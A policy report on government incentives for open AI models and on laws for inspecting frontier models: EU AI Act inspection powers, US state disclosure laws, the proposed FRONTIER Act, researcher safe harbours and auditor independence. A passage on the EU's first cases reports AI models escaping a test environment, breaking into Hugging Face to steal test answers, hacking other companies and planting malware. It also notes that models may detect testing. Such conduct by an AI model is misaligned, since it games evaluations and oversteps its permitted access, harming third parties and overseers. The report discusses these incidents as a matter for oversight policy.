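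A leading closed developer would probably be more willing to let auditors inspect its model than to publish the weights. A government contract could let the agency's auditors read internal test reports, fine-tune the model on the developer's servers and publish a summary. The developer would win the contract and keep its weights private. The $2.4 billion for the Genesis Mission suggests that these companies value their relationship with the government, which gives the government some bargaining power.

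To discourage open-washing, Nobel and colleagues want grants and contracts to refer to a recognised standard, such as the Open Source Initiative's, and they want independent auditors to check compliance. They also suggest that the Federal Trade Commission treat false claims of openness as a deceptive trade practice.

### Liability and the duty to inquire

Developers have less reason to publish a model if courts will hold them responsible for what other people do with it. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers responsible for modified versions of their models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Nobel and colleagues cite the bill as an example of unequal treatment of open developers, who can't monitor copies that other people have changed. They argue that open developers should face no heavier liability than closed ones. They would also hold organisations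 responsible instead of individual contributors, and expect more from a company like Meta than from a university.

Nobel and colleagues would give users part of the responsibility through a "duty to inquire", which would require them to read a model's documentation and monitor public reports of its faults. Riskier uses would require a more thorough assessment, though reading the documentation might be enough for a low-risk use. Developers could also attach standard risk labels that describe a model's limits and unsuitable uses.

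If a developer warned that its model gives unreliable drug doses for children, a hospital that used the model in a children's ward without checking the doses would bear more of the blame for an injury. Publishing a known fault would therefore give the developer some protection, and it would also help auditors.

Developers might respond by warning users about everything, as drug companies do in their leaflets, and users would learn little. The duty could also discourage people from choosing open models, since closed models come with less documentation to read and therefore fewer warnings to follow. Nobel and colleagues recognise this risk and propose standard assessments to keep the burden reasonable. A law could also apply the duty to users of closed models, and make the developers of those models liable for known faults they hid from users.

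Liability relief has another drawback when the party harmed is neither the user nor the developer. If criminals use an open model to attack a hospital, the hospital may have nobody it can realistically sue. Relief for developers would leave the hospital to bear the loss and weaken developers' reason to test models before release.

The value of liability protection to a leading developer depends on how much liability it faces now. If it expects to pay $20 million a year in claims and earns an extra $500 million by keeping its model closed, even complete immunity won't persuade it to publish. A university or a small company might decide differently, since a single lawsuit could ruin it.

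### Copyright protection in return for disclosure

Copyright law gives developers a reason to keep their training data secret, since a published list of it could become evidence in a lawsuit. Nobel and colleagues point out that open projects also tend to have less money for lawyers.

Nobel and colleagues propose that Congress protect open developers from certain copyright claims if they meet set standards of transparency and responsible practice. Congress could also create a compulsory licence pool, in which copyright holders would have to let developers train on their works for standard fees. Non-commercial open projects would pay little or nothing, and commercial closed ones more. Losing plaintiffs could be required to pay the developer's legal costs, to discourage weak lawsuits. Copyright holders would bear much of the cost of these proposals.

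Without a new law, US courts decide such cases under the fair use doctrine. They give most weight to the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. Nobel and colleagues want courts to count openness about methods in a developer's favour. But they warn that publishing the dataset itself could count against the developer, because people could then read the books in it without buying them.

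A protected developer could therefore publish a searchable index of its sources and keep the works private. An author could look up a book in the index, and an inspector could compare the index with the dataset to check that nothing was missing. This would also suit closed developers, who could disclose their data without publishing their weights.

Protection from copyright claims could be worth a lot to a leading developer. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors. The judge had ruled that training on their books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. A safe harbour that covered only training would therefore not have saved Anthropic the money, and one that also covered piracy would reward developers for breaking the law. A compromise would protect developers only for data they collect after the law takes effect, but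 that would not reveal what today's models were trained on.

The EU, Japan and Singapore have clearer copyright exceptions for this kind of copying, and these reduce the legal risk of training. Developers don't have to publish their data to qualify, so the exceptions are weak evidence of how a conditional safe harbour would work.

Governments could avoid part of the problem by supplying data that developers are free to republish. Nobel and colleagues suggest converting federal records into formats suited to training. The US National Archives alone holds about 13.5 billion pages of text.

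### Competition law

Nobel and colleagues propose that regulators require dominant companies to sell computing power or license important datasets on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, as some holders of telecoms patents already must. They also propose making those companies publish stable, documented APIs and let customers move their models and data to a rival's service. The dominant company would bear the cost, and smaller open developers would gain cheaper computing power and more ways to reach customers.

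These duties wouldn't reveal the inside of a closed model, but a stable API would help auditors repeat last month's tests knowing that the interface hadn't changed. For a valid comparison, the company would also have to keep the old version of the model available.

Nobel and colleagues also suggest that regulators treat companies more leniently under antitrust law if they support open models, and give Meta's Llama as an example. This could persuade a large company to open its models, since approval for one merger may be worth billions of dollars. But it would serve the public poorly, because a merger is hard to undo, while a company can stop publishing its models whenever it likes. Meta kept its best 2026 model, Muse Wonder, closed, so leniency granted for Llama would not have secured access to it.

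Openness can also help a company become dominant. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a civil liberties group that supports open models, acknowledges that Google's open-source phone and browser software increased Google's power. It adds that Apple and Microsoft would probably be even stronger without that competition. A regulator should therefore judge a merger by its effects on the market, regardless of what the company releases openly.

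### Paying for publication

Hedlin proposes an advance market commitment, in which the government would set performance and safety criteria and promise a fixed sum to any American developer that publishes a model meeting them. It would pay only on delivery and take no shares in the company. Hedlin thinks the total would have to be tens of billions of dollars. Some open-weight developers struggle to raise money because investors doubt that giving away weights can be profitable, and a promised payment could reassure them. Donors used the same method when they committed $1.5 billion to buy pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries, but no government has tried it with a frontier model.

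A closed developer would accept such an offer only if

payment ≥ income lost on this model + income lost on newer models + cost of release.

Suppose a model earns a profit of $200 million a month at launch, and newer models cause that figure to halve every three months. The total profit still to come after t months is

V(t) = 200 × (3 / ln 2) × 2^(−t/3) ≈ 866 × 2^(−t/3) million dollars.

| Months after launch | Profit still to come |
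|---|---|
| 0 | $866 million |
| 6 | $216 million |
| 12 | $54 million |

A government could thus buy the publication of a year-old model for about a sixteenth of the price at launch, if there were no other costs. But rivals might learn enough from the weights to take business from the developer's newer models. If that cost the developer another $100 million, it would want at least $154 million plus the cost of release. The figures are invented, but they suggest that paying to have a model published after a year would be much cheaper than paying for publication at launch. Rivals would learn less if equally good open models were already available.

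Delaying release also has safety advantages, although a payment can't make a dangerous model safe to publish. The contract would need to require a final round of tests before release and allow either side to cancel. It should also specify the exact model version and require the training records and internal safety reports that researchers can't reconstruct from the weights.

Hedlin also proposes letting closed developers keep their weights but sell open-weight developers the right to train on their models' answers. A closed developer might like this, because it would be paid for distillation that rivals may attempt anyway. But auditors would get the weights of a different model, so they would still have to test whether their findings held for the closed one.

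### The objections

*AI model openness is a question for the market, not regulators* (Reason Foundation, 2024) argues that developers should be free to choose how open to be. The paper mainly opposes restrictions on open models, but the same principle is an argument against subsidizing openness. Companies know more than officials about the downsides of a release, and Meta, Mistral and Amazon all found reasons to publish weights.

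Markets are less effective at opening up training data and internal safety reports, because publishing these mainly benefits outsiders. The Center for Democracy & Technology cites a European Commission estimate that companies invested about €1 billion in open-source software in 2018, which added €65 billion to €95 billion to the European economy. If this is even roughly right, most of the benefit went to people other than the investors. However, the companies invested without being paid to publish, and the estimate covers ordinary software, which is much cheaper to use and adapt than a large AI model.

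Subsidies can also go to companies that would have published anyway. Suppose a government pays ten developers $500 million each, and eight of them already planned to release their weights. It has spent $5 billion on two additional models, or $2.5 billion each. Paying for the parts that commercial developers usually withhold would waste less money.

The same objection applies to the grant to Ai2, because Ai2 already published everything. But the money lets it train larger and better models than it could otherwise afford. In Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models*, Lambert argues for funding organisations whose economic interests don't conflict with releasing strong open models. A government that wants more fully open models may do better by supporting such organisations than by trying to change the plans of a company that profits from secrecy.

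Many supporters of open models would profit from these policies. Hedlin's idea of training open models on closed models' answers draws on an article by Sequoia, a venture capital firm. Venture firms own shares in start-ups, which benefit from cheap models, and a subsidy for open-weight developers could raise the value of those the firms have invested in. In July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft and IBM were among the companies that signed a letter endorsing open-weight models (Combs, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft and IBM among companies endorsing open-weight AI models*). Nvidia sells chips to people who run such models and supplies the chips for the Ai2 project that it helps to fund.

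Investors' and chip makers' interest in open models doesn't make their arguments wrong. The claim that open models help small companies has some independent support. Businesses told the Center for Democracy & Technology that frequent changes to closed models made it harder to keep their own products stable. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, claims that open models strengthen cybersecurity, but this needs more evidence because the open model GLM-5.3 could help attackers as well as defenders. Investors and chip makers need only the weights to be public, so they have little reason to press for the training data and safety records that auditors lack.

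### Which developers would respond

| Inducement | Who pays | Leading closed developer | Smaller or already open developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power and grants | Taxpayers, sometimes with a company | Little effect | Can train models it couldn't otherwise afford |
| Purchasing preference for open models | Agencies | Little effect unless the contracts are very large | More customers |
| Inspection rights in contracts | Agencies and the developer | May admit inspectors | Useful for logs and records, but costly to host |
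| Lighter liability | Users and injured people | Little effect at present | Less risk of ruin |
| Copyright safe harbour | Copyright holders | May disclose its data | Less risk in publishing data it already discloses |
| Antitrust leniency | Rivals and consumers | May publish some models | No use |
| Payment after a delay | Taxpayers | May publish older models | Extra income |

The best offers a government can make to a leading closed developer are a large contract with inspection rights, copyright protection in return for disclosing its data, and payment for publishing an older model. Only the payment would make any of the developer's weights public. None of these offers is likely to get its newest model published, because the government would have to replace the income from that model when it is highest, and the developer may have good safety reasons to refuse.

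A government with a limited budget could start by putting inspection rights into contracts it already plans to sign. It could then offer to buy a year-old closed model and its training records, and see whether any developer names a price.

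## Laws that require or protect outside inspection

A developer can decline government money or contracts, but a law applies without its consent. A law can let officials inspect a model directly, require the developer to publish information or hire an auditor, or stop the developer from punishing researchers who test the model without an invitation.

The EU has given its officials the power to inspect AI models. California and New York require disclosure, and a bill in Congress would add audits. Researchers who work without a company's invitation still depend largely on companies' promises.

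### The EU's power to inspect a model

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to compel developers to cooperate. The European Union's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024) lets the Commission demand the records that the Act requires developers to keep, and any other information it needs to check that they are complying.

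Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model to check compliance when the answers to a document request fall short, or to investigate a systemic risk, especially after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can then appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. Each request must state its purpose, a deadline and the fines for refusing.

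Article 92 mentions APIs, source code and "further appropriate technical means", which left unclear how deep an inspection could go. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August, clarifies much of this. Access may include the weights, the computers that host the model and the ability to change the model's internal state while it runs. It can extend to every level of access that the developer's employees have. The developer can't set limits, such as a very slow connection, that would seriously hinder the evaluation.

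On paper, this is much deeper access than METR or the UK AI Security Institute has had to the strongest closed models. For example, an inspector could examine activations for signs that a model recognises a test, instead of relying on the developer's staff to do it.

The Commission can also require the developer to turn off any logging of the inspectors' activity. This prevents the developer from seeing the test questions, though a model may still detect that it is being tested.

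Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and review any contracts between the expert and developers over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify the expert. This may be unavoidable, because many people who know how to test frontier models have worked for the companies that make them. Developers can object to an expert, but they don't choose or hire one.

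A developer can be fined just for blocking an evaluation, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The fine can reach the Act's usual maximum of 3% of worldwide turnover, or €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. In urgent cases, the Commission can also keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage and the developer appears at first sight to have broken the Act.

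The public may learn little from an inspection. The implementing regulation doesn't require the Commission to publish what its inspectors find, and it protects business secrets in the Commission's files. A confidential inspection can still lead to a safer model, but other researchers can't check the inspectors' work.

### What signatories to the Code of Practice promise

Developers of the riskiest general-purpose AI (GPAI) models can sign the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). Signatories accept that they will often need "at least the state of the art" in assessing and reducing systemic risks. Most relevant developers have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, though Meta declined in 2025.

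Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises two exceptions: the developer has shown that the model is as safe as one already assessed, or it can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. The first exception could matter a lot for a company that releases a slightly better model every few weeks, because small changes between releases may add up to a large difference.

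The evaluators are supposed to get adequate access, which can include activations, gradients, output probabilities, chains of thought and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels that would determine which of these a given evaluation needs. The AI Office has also held a workshop on how to judge evaluators' qualifications and independence, which the European Commission describes in *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

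Evaluations under the Code differ from inspections under Article 92 mainly in who controls them. Under the Code, the developer picks the evaluators and negotiates their access. The Commission has some influence over those negotiations because it can conduct its own inspection of the model if it finds the evaluators' report inadequate.

### The first cases

Before August 2026, developers could refuse the Commission access to their models. OpenAI granted it access to a new model that spring, while Anthropic was under pressure to do the same with Claude Mythos, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. A Commission spokesperson said then that once the AI Office's powers took effect, it would make sure it got access to Mythos if needed.

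The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. More than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received them, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers in the EU, reports that each was titled "Simple request for information" and that developers of systemic-risk models got extra questions.

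Two incidents that became public in July made the requests more urgent. OpenAI's models escaped a test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing website, to steal the answers to their test. Anthropic then checked its records and found that its models had hacked three other companies earlier in the year, after a contractor put a test environment online by mistake. The models stole data from one company and planted malware at another. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) point out in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* that the public knows about these failures only because the companies chose to disclose them.

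In October the Commission revealed that it had questioned both companies. It had found that the documents they had voluntarily supplied were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a Euronews story. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The doubt is about models that escape from testing, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). It probably comes from Article 2, which excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. At least one of the OpenAI models involved was already on the market and another was still in testing, so each side has facts that support its case.

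If the exclusion applies, the EU's strongest inspection power would start only when a model goes on sale. A developer can use a model internally for months before that, and a model can do harm during testing, as these two incidents showed.

The AI Office may also have too few people to use its powers often. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), about one for each company that received a request in August. The office can call on a panel of 60 independent experts. A new tool, described in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), lets developers' employees report violations securely, and a report that shows inspectors where to look could save them weeks.

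The Commission says it prefers to talk with developers first and use its formal powers only if that fails. The enforcement steps it has made public so far are requests for information. Developers also have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. It is therefore too early to judge whether the power to inspect weights and source code will reveal faults that documents and outside evaluators do not.

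### The US Federal Trade Commission

The US has no equivalent of Article 92, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can investigate AI companies under the FTC Act, an ordinary consumer law that bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The act lets the agency demand documents, written answers and testimony. If a company refuses, the FTC can ask a federal court to order it to comply. The FTC sent demands to Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026.

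This power works best against a specific public claim. If a developer tells customers that it deletes their conversations after 30 days, the FTC can demand the deletion records and question the engineers without needing to examine the model's weights. The FTC would have more trouble with a developer that made no promises and released a dangerous model, because it would have to show that the release was unfair to consumers.

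The FTC Act has no special provision for outside experts to test a model. The agency usually keeps what it collects confidential unless it brings a case. However, a settlement can require a company to admit inspectors on a continuing basis. Facebook's 2012 settlement with the FTC required the company to have an outside assessor review its privacy programme every two years. In 2017 the accounting firm PwC reported that Facebook's controls were working, although the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had by then obtained data on tens of millions of users.

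### Disclosure in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework, which is a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report with each new model and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

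SB 53 does not require any outside inspection. A developer's report on a new model must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but a developer that used none can simply say so. The public can then compare the company's plan with the company's own account of what it did. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, and they may be the only people able to tell the state that an account is false.

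Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but the state defines the term narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer counts only if it makes a catastrophe materially more likely and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but a catastrophe means a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

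Goyal and colleagues report that the Hugging Face break-in did not trigger a mandatory report. The models escaped their test environment and hacked another company, but nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. OpenAI did notify the EU of the incident under the AI Act, according to an article cited in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

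A high reporting threshold reduces the number of trivial reports the state receives, but it can also exclude near misses. These are often the most useful incidents to learn from, because investigators can find the cause before anyone is hurt. A law could require brief, confidential reports of any unauthorised access to an outside computer, and full reports of serious cases.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to publish their safety plans. They must report an incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days. The law creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers and publish a yearly report. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The new office gives the state experts to read what developers submit, but the law doesn't require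 developers to hire an outside auditor.

### The FRONTIER Act

A bill in Congress would require audits of the largest developers. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it in July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and adds duties as companies get bigger:

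| Developer, over the past three years | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Any developer of a frontier model | Publish a report with each new model, report critical safety incidents |
| Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year to check compliance with it |
| Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Also hire a government-licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

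The auditor carrying out the yearly audit would get access to the records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the work. The developer could require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises and could restrict note-taking. Neither side could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment couldn't depend on the audit's result. Within 30 days of getting the report, the developer would have to publish a summary and a copy of the report with permitted redactions.

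This audit has a clear standard, but it is a safety framework that the developer itself writes. If the framework commits the developer to testing each model for help with biological weapons before release, the auditor can check the dates and records of the tests. If it commits the developer only to "consider" such tests, the developer could pass while doing very little. The bill would let a new Commerce Department official set minimum requirements for frameworks, and the audit's rigor would depend largely on how precise those requirements were.

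The licensed verifier would judge whether the framework and the company's safeguards provide "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. This prevents the company from setting the test for its own safeguards, but the standard is very hard to apply. Two competent verifiers could disagree about a model's chance of contributing to a disaster, and even if they agreed that it was 1 in 10,000, they could disagree about whether the model's benefits justify that risk. Each verifier would have to submit its proposed tests and methods to the government when applying for a licence, which would at least make its assumptions clear before it began work.

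The verifier would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften it first. The report would have to describe any significant limit on the verifier's access. Readers could then tell whether a clean result came from a thorough inspection or a restricted one. If a government official thought the developer had removed too much from the public version, the Commerce Department could compare it with the original.

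Under the bill, a verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. This would give verifiers a reason to report problems. But people harmed in a catastrophe couldn't sue the verifier unless it had caused death or serious injury through wilful misconduct. Verifiers might be unable to get insurance without this immunity, but it would leave the licensing authority as the main check on careless work.

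The bill defines a critical safety incident much as California's law does, except that loss of control over a model, or unauthorised access to its weights, would count even if nobody was hurt. The Hugging Face break-in would therefore probably have had to be reported within 72 hours, though the bill doesn't define "loss of control" and a developer might dispute that the term applied.

Developers that broke these rules could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately. A company that spent a year refusing to let a verifier in could owe $365 million. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its development or use, and disobeying that order could bring penalties of up to $10 million a day.

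A weakness of the bill is that the government could raise its 10^26 threshold but not lower it. If developers found ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, those models could fall outside the law, and only Congress could bring them back in.

The FRONTIER Act would also bar states from adopting or enforcing rules that place "new substantive obligations" on developers in disclosure, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risk. Jay Obernolte, one of its sponsors, says this would prevent a patchwork of rules, according to his office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether existing duties under SB 53 would survive. States could still protect children and regulate how businesses use AI.

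Freedman and Hadfield support the bill and expect it to create a market for independent verification, which insurers could rely on. Freedman runs Fathom, which promotes licensed verifiers, so the endorsement isn't neutral. Until Congress acts, outside audits of the largest US developers depend mainly on voluntary commitments, such as the White House accord of September 2026.

### What happened when New York City required audits

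New York City's Local Law 144 requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. Employers must use an independent auditor, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial or ethnic group:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 40% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants, the ratio for women is 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. The law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish any ratio and keep using the tool. But rejected applicants could use a low ratio as evidence in a discrimination lawsuit, which gives employers a reason not to publish one.

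In *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other 373 employers didn't necessarily break the law by not posting an audit. Some may not have used hiring software, and the law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, that roughly means the tool's output is the only criterion, counts for more than any other, or overrules the others. An employer can decide for itself that its recruiters give the software less weight than that, and it doesn't have to publish its reasoning. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law or exempt from it.

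The city's enforcement didn't resolve the uncertainty. New York's state comptroller reported in December 2025 that the responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years, but applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool they haven't been told about.

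The penalties are also small. An employer faces up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, with each day counting as a separate violation. A full year of violations would cost at most about $550,000, so a large employer that expected no investigation might reasonably ignore the risk.

The FRONTIER Act avoids some of these problems. Whether a company is covered would depend on its computing power, revenue and spending, which are easier to check than how much software influenced a recruiter. Large developers would have to register, so the government would have a list of the companies that had to give it an audit. There would also be few enough companies for officials to contact each one.

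But frontier audits would be much harder. Although an impact ratio needs only selection rates, the city's rules left auditors to decide how much data was enough. A verifier of frontier models would have to judge the chance of events that have never happened. If the government licensed verifiers before settling how they should do this, companies might comply fully and the public still wouldn't know how reliable the verifiers' reports were.

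### Researchers whom nobody invited

Official inspectors and hired auditors can examine only a few models. Thousands of other researchers can test the public versions, but they risk breaking the developer's terms of service.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues wrote in a 2024 post for the Knight First Amendment Institute, based on a longer paper with 23 authors, that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney often prohibited the kind of testing that finds safety faults. For instance, a researcher who wants to know whether a chatbot encourages self-harm has to send it many messages written as if by people in distress, which the company's automated filters can flag as misuse.

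A company can close a researcher's account. That may end several other projects that rely on the same model, and companies often had no clear process for appeal. A criminal who loses an account can open another under a false name. Account bans can therefore deter honest researchers more than the attackers they are meant to stop.

Researchers also fear lawsuits. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, punishes unauthorised access to computers. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, which can include software. When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued that the newspaper had in effect hacked its product to get evidence. OpenAI was responding to a lawsuit, so its argument doesn't show that it would sue an academic, but a university lawyer might still advise caution.

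### Safe harbours

The 2024 proposal calls for companies to make two promises to people who test a model in good faith and follow the company's rules for reporting faults. The legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue them, and the technical safe harbour is a promise not to close or restrict their accounts for the testing. A researcher needs both, because a company that has promised not to sue can still end a project by closing an account.

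The protection would cover any undesirable output that a company's terms prohibit, including bias and dangerous advice. Many companies already protected people who reported ordinary security flaws, such as a way to read another customer's messages, but these policies didn't usually cover a model's behaviour. Meta and Anthropic also kept "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher was acting in good faith, so researchers couldn't be sure of protection even for security work.

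The obvious objection is that an attacker who asks a model for a nerve agent recipe could claim to be a researcher testing its safeguards. The Knight First Amendment Institute post suggests that independent third parties could review researchers' applications in advance, or at least examine disputed account closures. Researchers would still have to obey the law and disclose faults responsibly, and companies could still block dangerous answers. Advance review would be safer for the most dangerous subjects, but it is hardly necessary for testing whether a chatbot gives worse tax advice in Spanish.

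Some companies changed their policies quickly. After seeing an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Cohere, a Canadian developer, allowed stress tests and attacks on its API if researchers reported what they found, but made no explicit legal promise.

Researchers also sought protection from copyright law. The US Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions from section 1201 every three years, and security researchers had already won one. In the round that ended in October 2024, supporters asked for an exemption for research into bias and other faults in generative AI, and the government refused. The Copyright Office recognised the value of the research but concluded that most of the obstacles, such as closed accounts, didn't come from section 1201. An exemption would have protected researchers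 from one kind of lawsuit, but companies could still have banned them.

The EU's Code of Practice has since given some researchers stronger protection. After releasing a model, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to it, including versions with fewer safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate legally or technically against evaluators for their work or publications, as long as the evaluators act responsibly, for example by not deliberately disrupting the service, misusing customers' data or endangering public safety. Signatories normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days after they learn of the findings.

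These promises are similar to the 2024 proposal and add the right to publish. However, the company sets the criteria for applicants, so the promises may not help a researcher whom it turns down or one who tests through an ordinary account.

In the US, HackerOne, which runs fault-reporting programmes for other companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing as authorised. It doesn't bind other companies, and because it is voluntary, those that adopt it can withdraw when the research becomes embarrassing. A law could make the protection permanent. Congress could start by stating that breaching a chatbot's terms during good-faith research is not hacking.

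### Comparing the routes

| Law or promise | Who inspects | What they may see | What becomes public | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | AI Office or experts it appoints | Documents, then anything up to full employee access | Nothing, unless the Commission decides to publish | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| FTC Act | FTC staff | Documents, written answers, testimony | Usually nothing unless there is a case | Depends on the case |
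| SB 53 | Nobody | Only what the developer reports | Safety framework, report on each new model | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (from 2027) | State office reviews reports | Only what the developer reports | Safety plan, yearly state report | $1 million, then $3 million |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Yearly auditor, plus a licensed verifier for the largest developers | Necessary records, staff and systems | Summaries and redacted reports | $1 million per violation per day |
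| Local Law 144 | Auditor independent of the employer and vendor | Data on whom the tool selects | Impact ratios | $500, then $1,500 per violation per day |
| Safe harbour | Any researcher who meets the conditions | Usually what a customer sees | Whatever the researcher publishes | Usually none |

The EU's power is the most useful one now in force for checking a claim that a model can't break into a company's network without human help. Inspectors could fine-tune the model and examine its activations to look for a hidden ability. The FRONTIER Act might allow the same, but its access clause refers to materials and systems without mentioning weights or fine-tuning, so a developer could argue that a verifier doesn't need either.

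A yearly auditor with access to staff and records would probably be better than a team of model testers at checking whether a company followed its own safety plan. SB 53 requires California's largest AI developers to publish such plans, so the state could require audits against them without first writing a standard.

Safe harbours are useful for finding faults that nobody anticipated in a contract or statute, such as a chatbot that gives poor medical advice in one language. They cost governments almost nothing and let researchers publish their evidence. They don't give anyone access to a model's internals, but if an uninvited researcher finds a serious fault through an ordinary account, that could give the AI Office a reason to use its deeper access.

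## Voluntary audits and the independence of auditors

No US law yet requires an outside audit of a frontier AI model, so developers can decide whether to have one and on what terms. Auditors who accept a company's terms may still do honest work, but readers need to know how much of the audit the company controlled. Independence has five parts:

- Selection: who chooses the auditor. A developer that chooses can avoid the strictest candidates.
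- Payment: who funds the work. An auditor that lives on a client's fees has a reason not to upset the client.
- Scope: who decides what the auditor may ask. A narrow scope can keep the worst problem out of a report that is accurate in every line.
- Publication: who decides what the public reads.
- Oversight: who checks the auditor's work and can punish carelessness.

Letting developers choose their auditors can bias the results even if every auditor is honest. Suppose five firms each have an even chance of approving a borderline model, independently of one another. A developer that hires one at random gets approval half the time. If the developer can learn all five firms' views first and hire one that would approve the model, its chance of approval rises to 1 − 0.5^5, or about 97%.

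### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised to monitor their models' abilities and alignment (whether a model does what its developer intends), and to give their safety staff enough authority to stop models from hacking into other systems. They also promised outside assessments and an independent board committee to review progress. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

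In December the companies, with SpaceX now representing its subsidiary xAI, agreed dates with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| What each company agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
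| Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent directors to check whether it is complying | 31 January 2027 |

Companies face no penalty for missing a date, and auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could keep its promise by signing a contract on December 31, even if the auditor took years to report. None of the December commitments includes publishing the auditor's findings.

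The companies also have to hire their auditors a month before they have to have any standards for an auditor to check. The standards are internal, so each company can write its own. A newly hired auditor could help write them, but would then be judging its own work.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, also warns about firms that help design the controls they later assess. Desai adds that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Desai's remedy should be treated with care because Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and would gain if the companies had to use accredited firms. But anyone can check whether the accord leaves these terms undefined.

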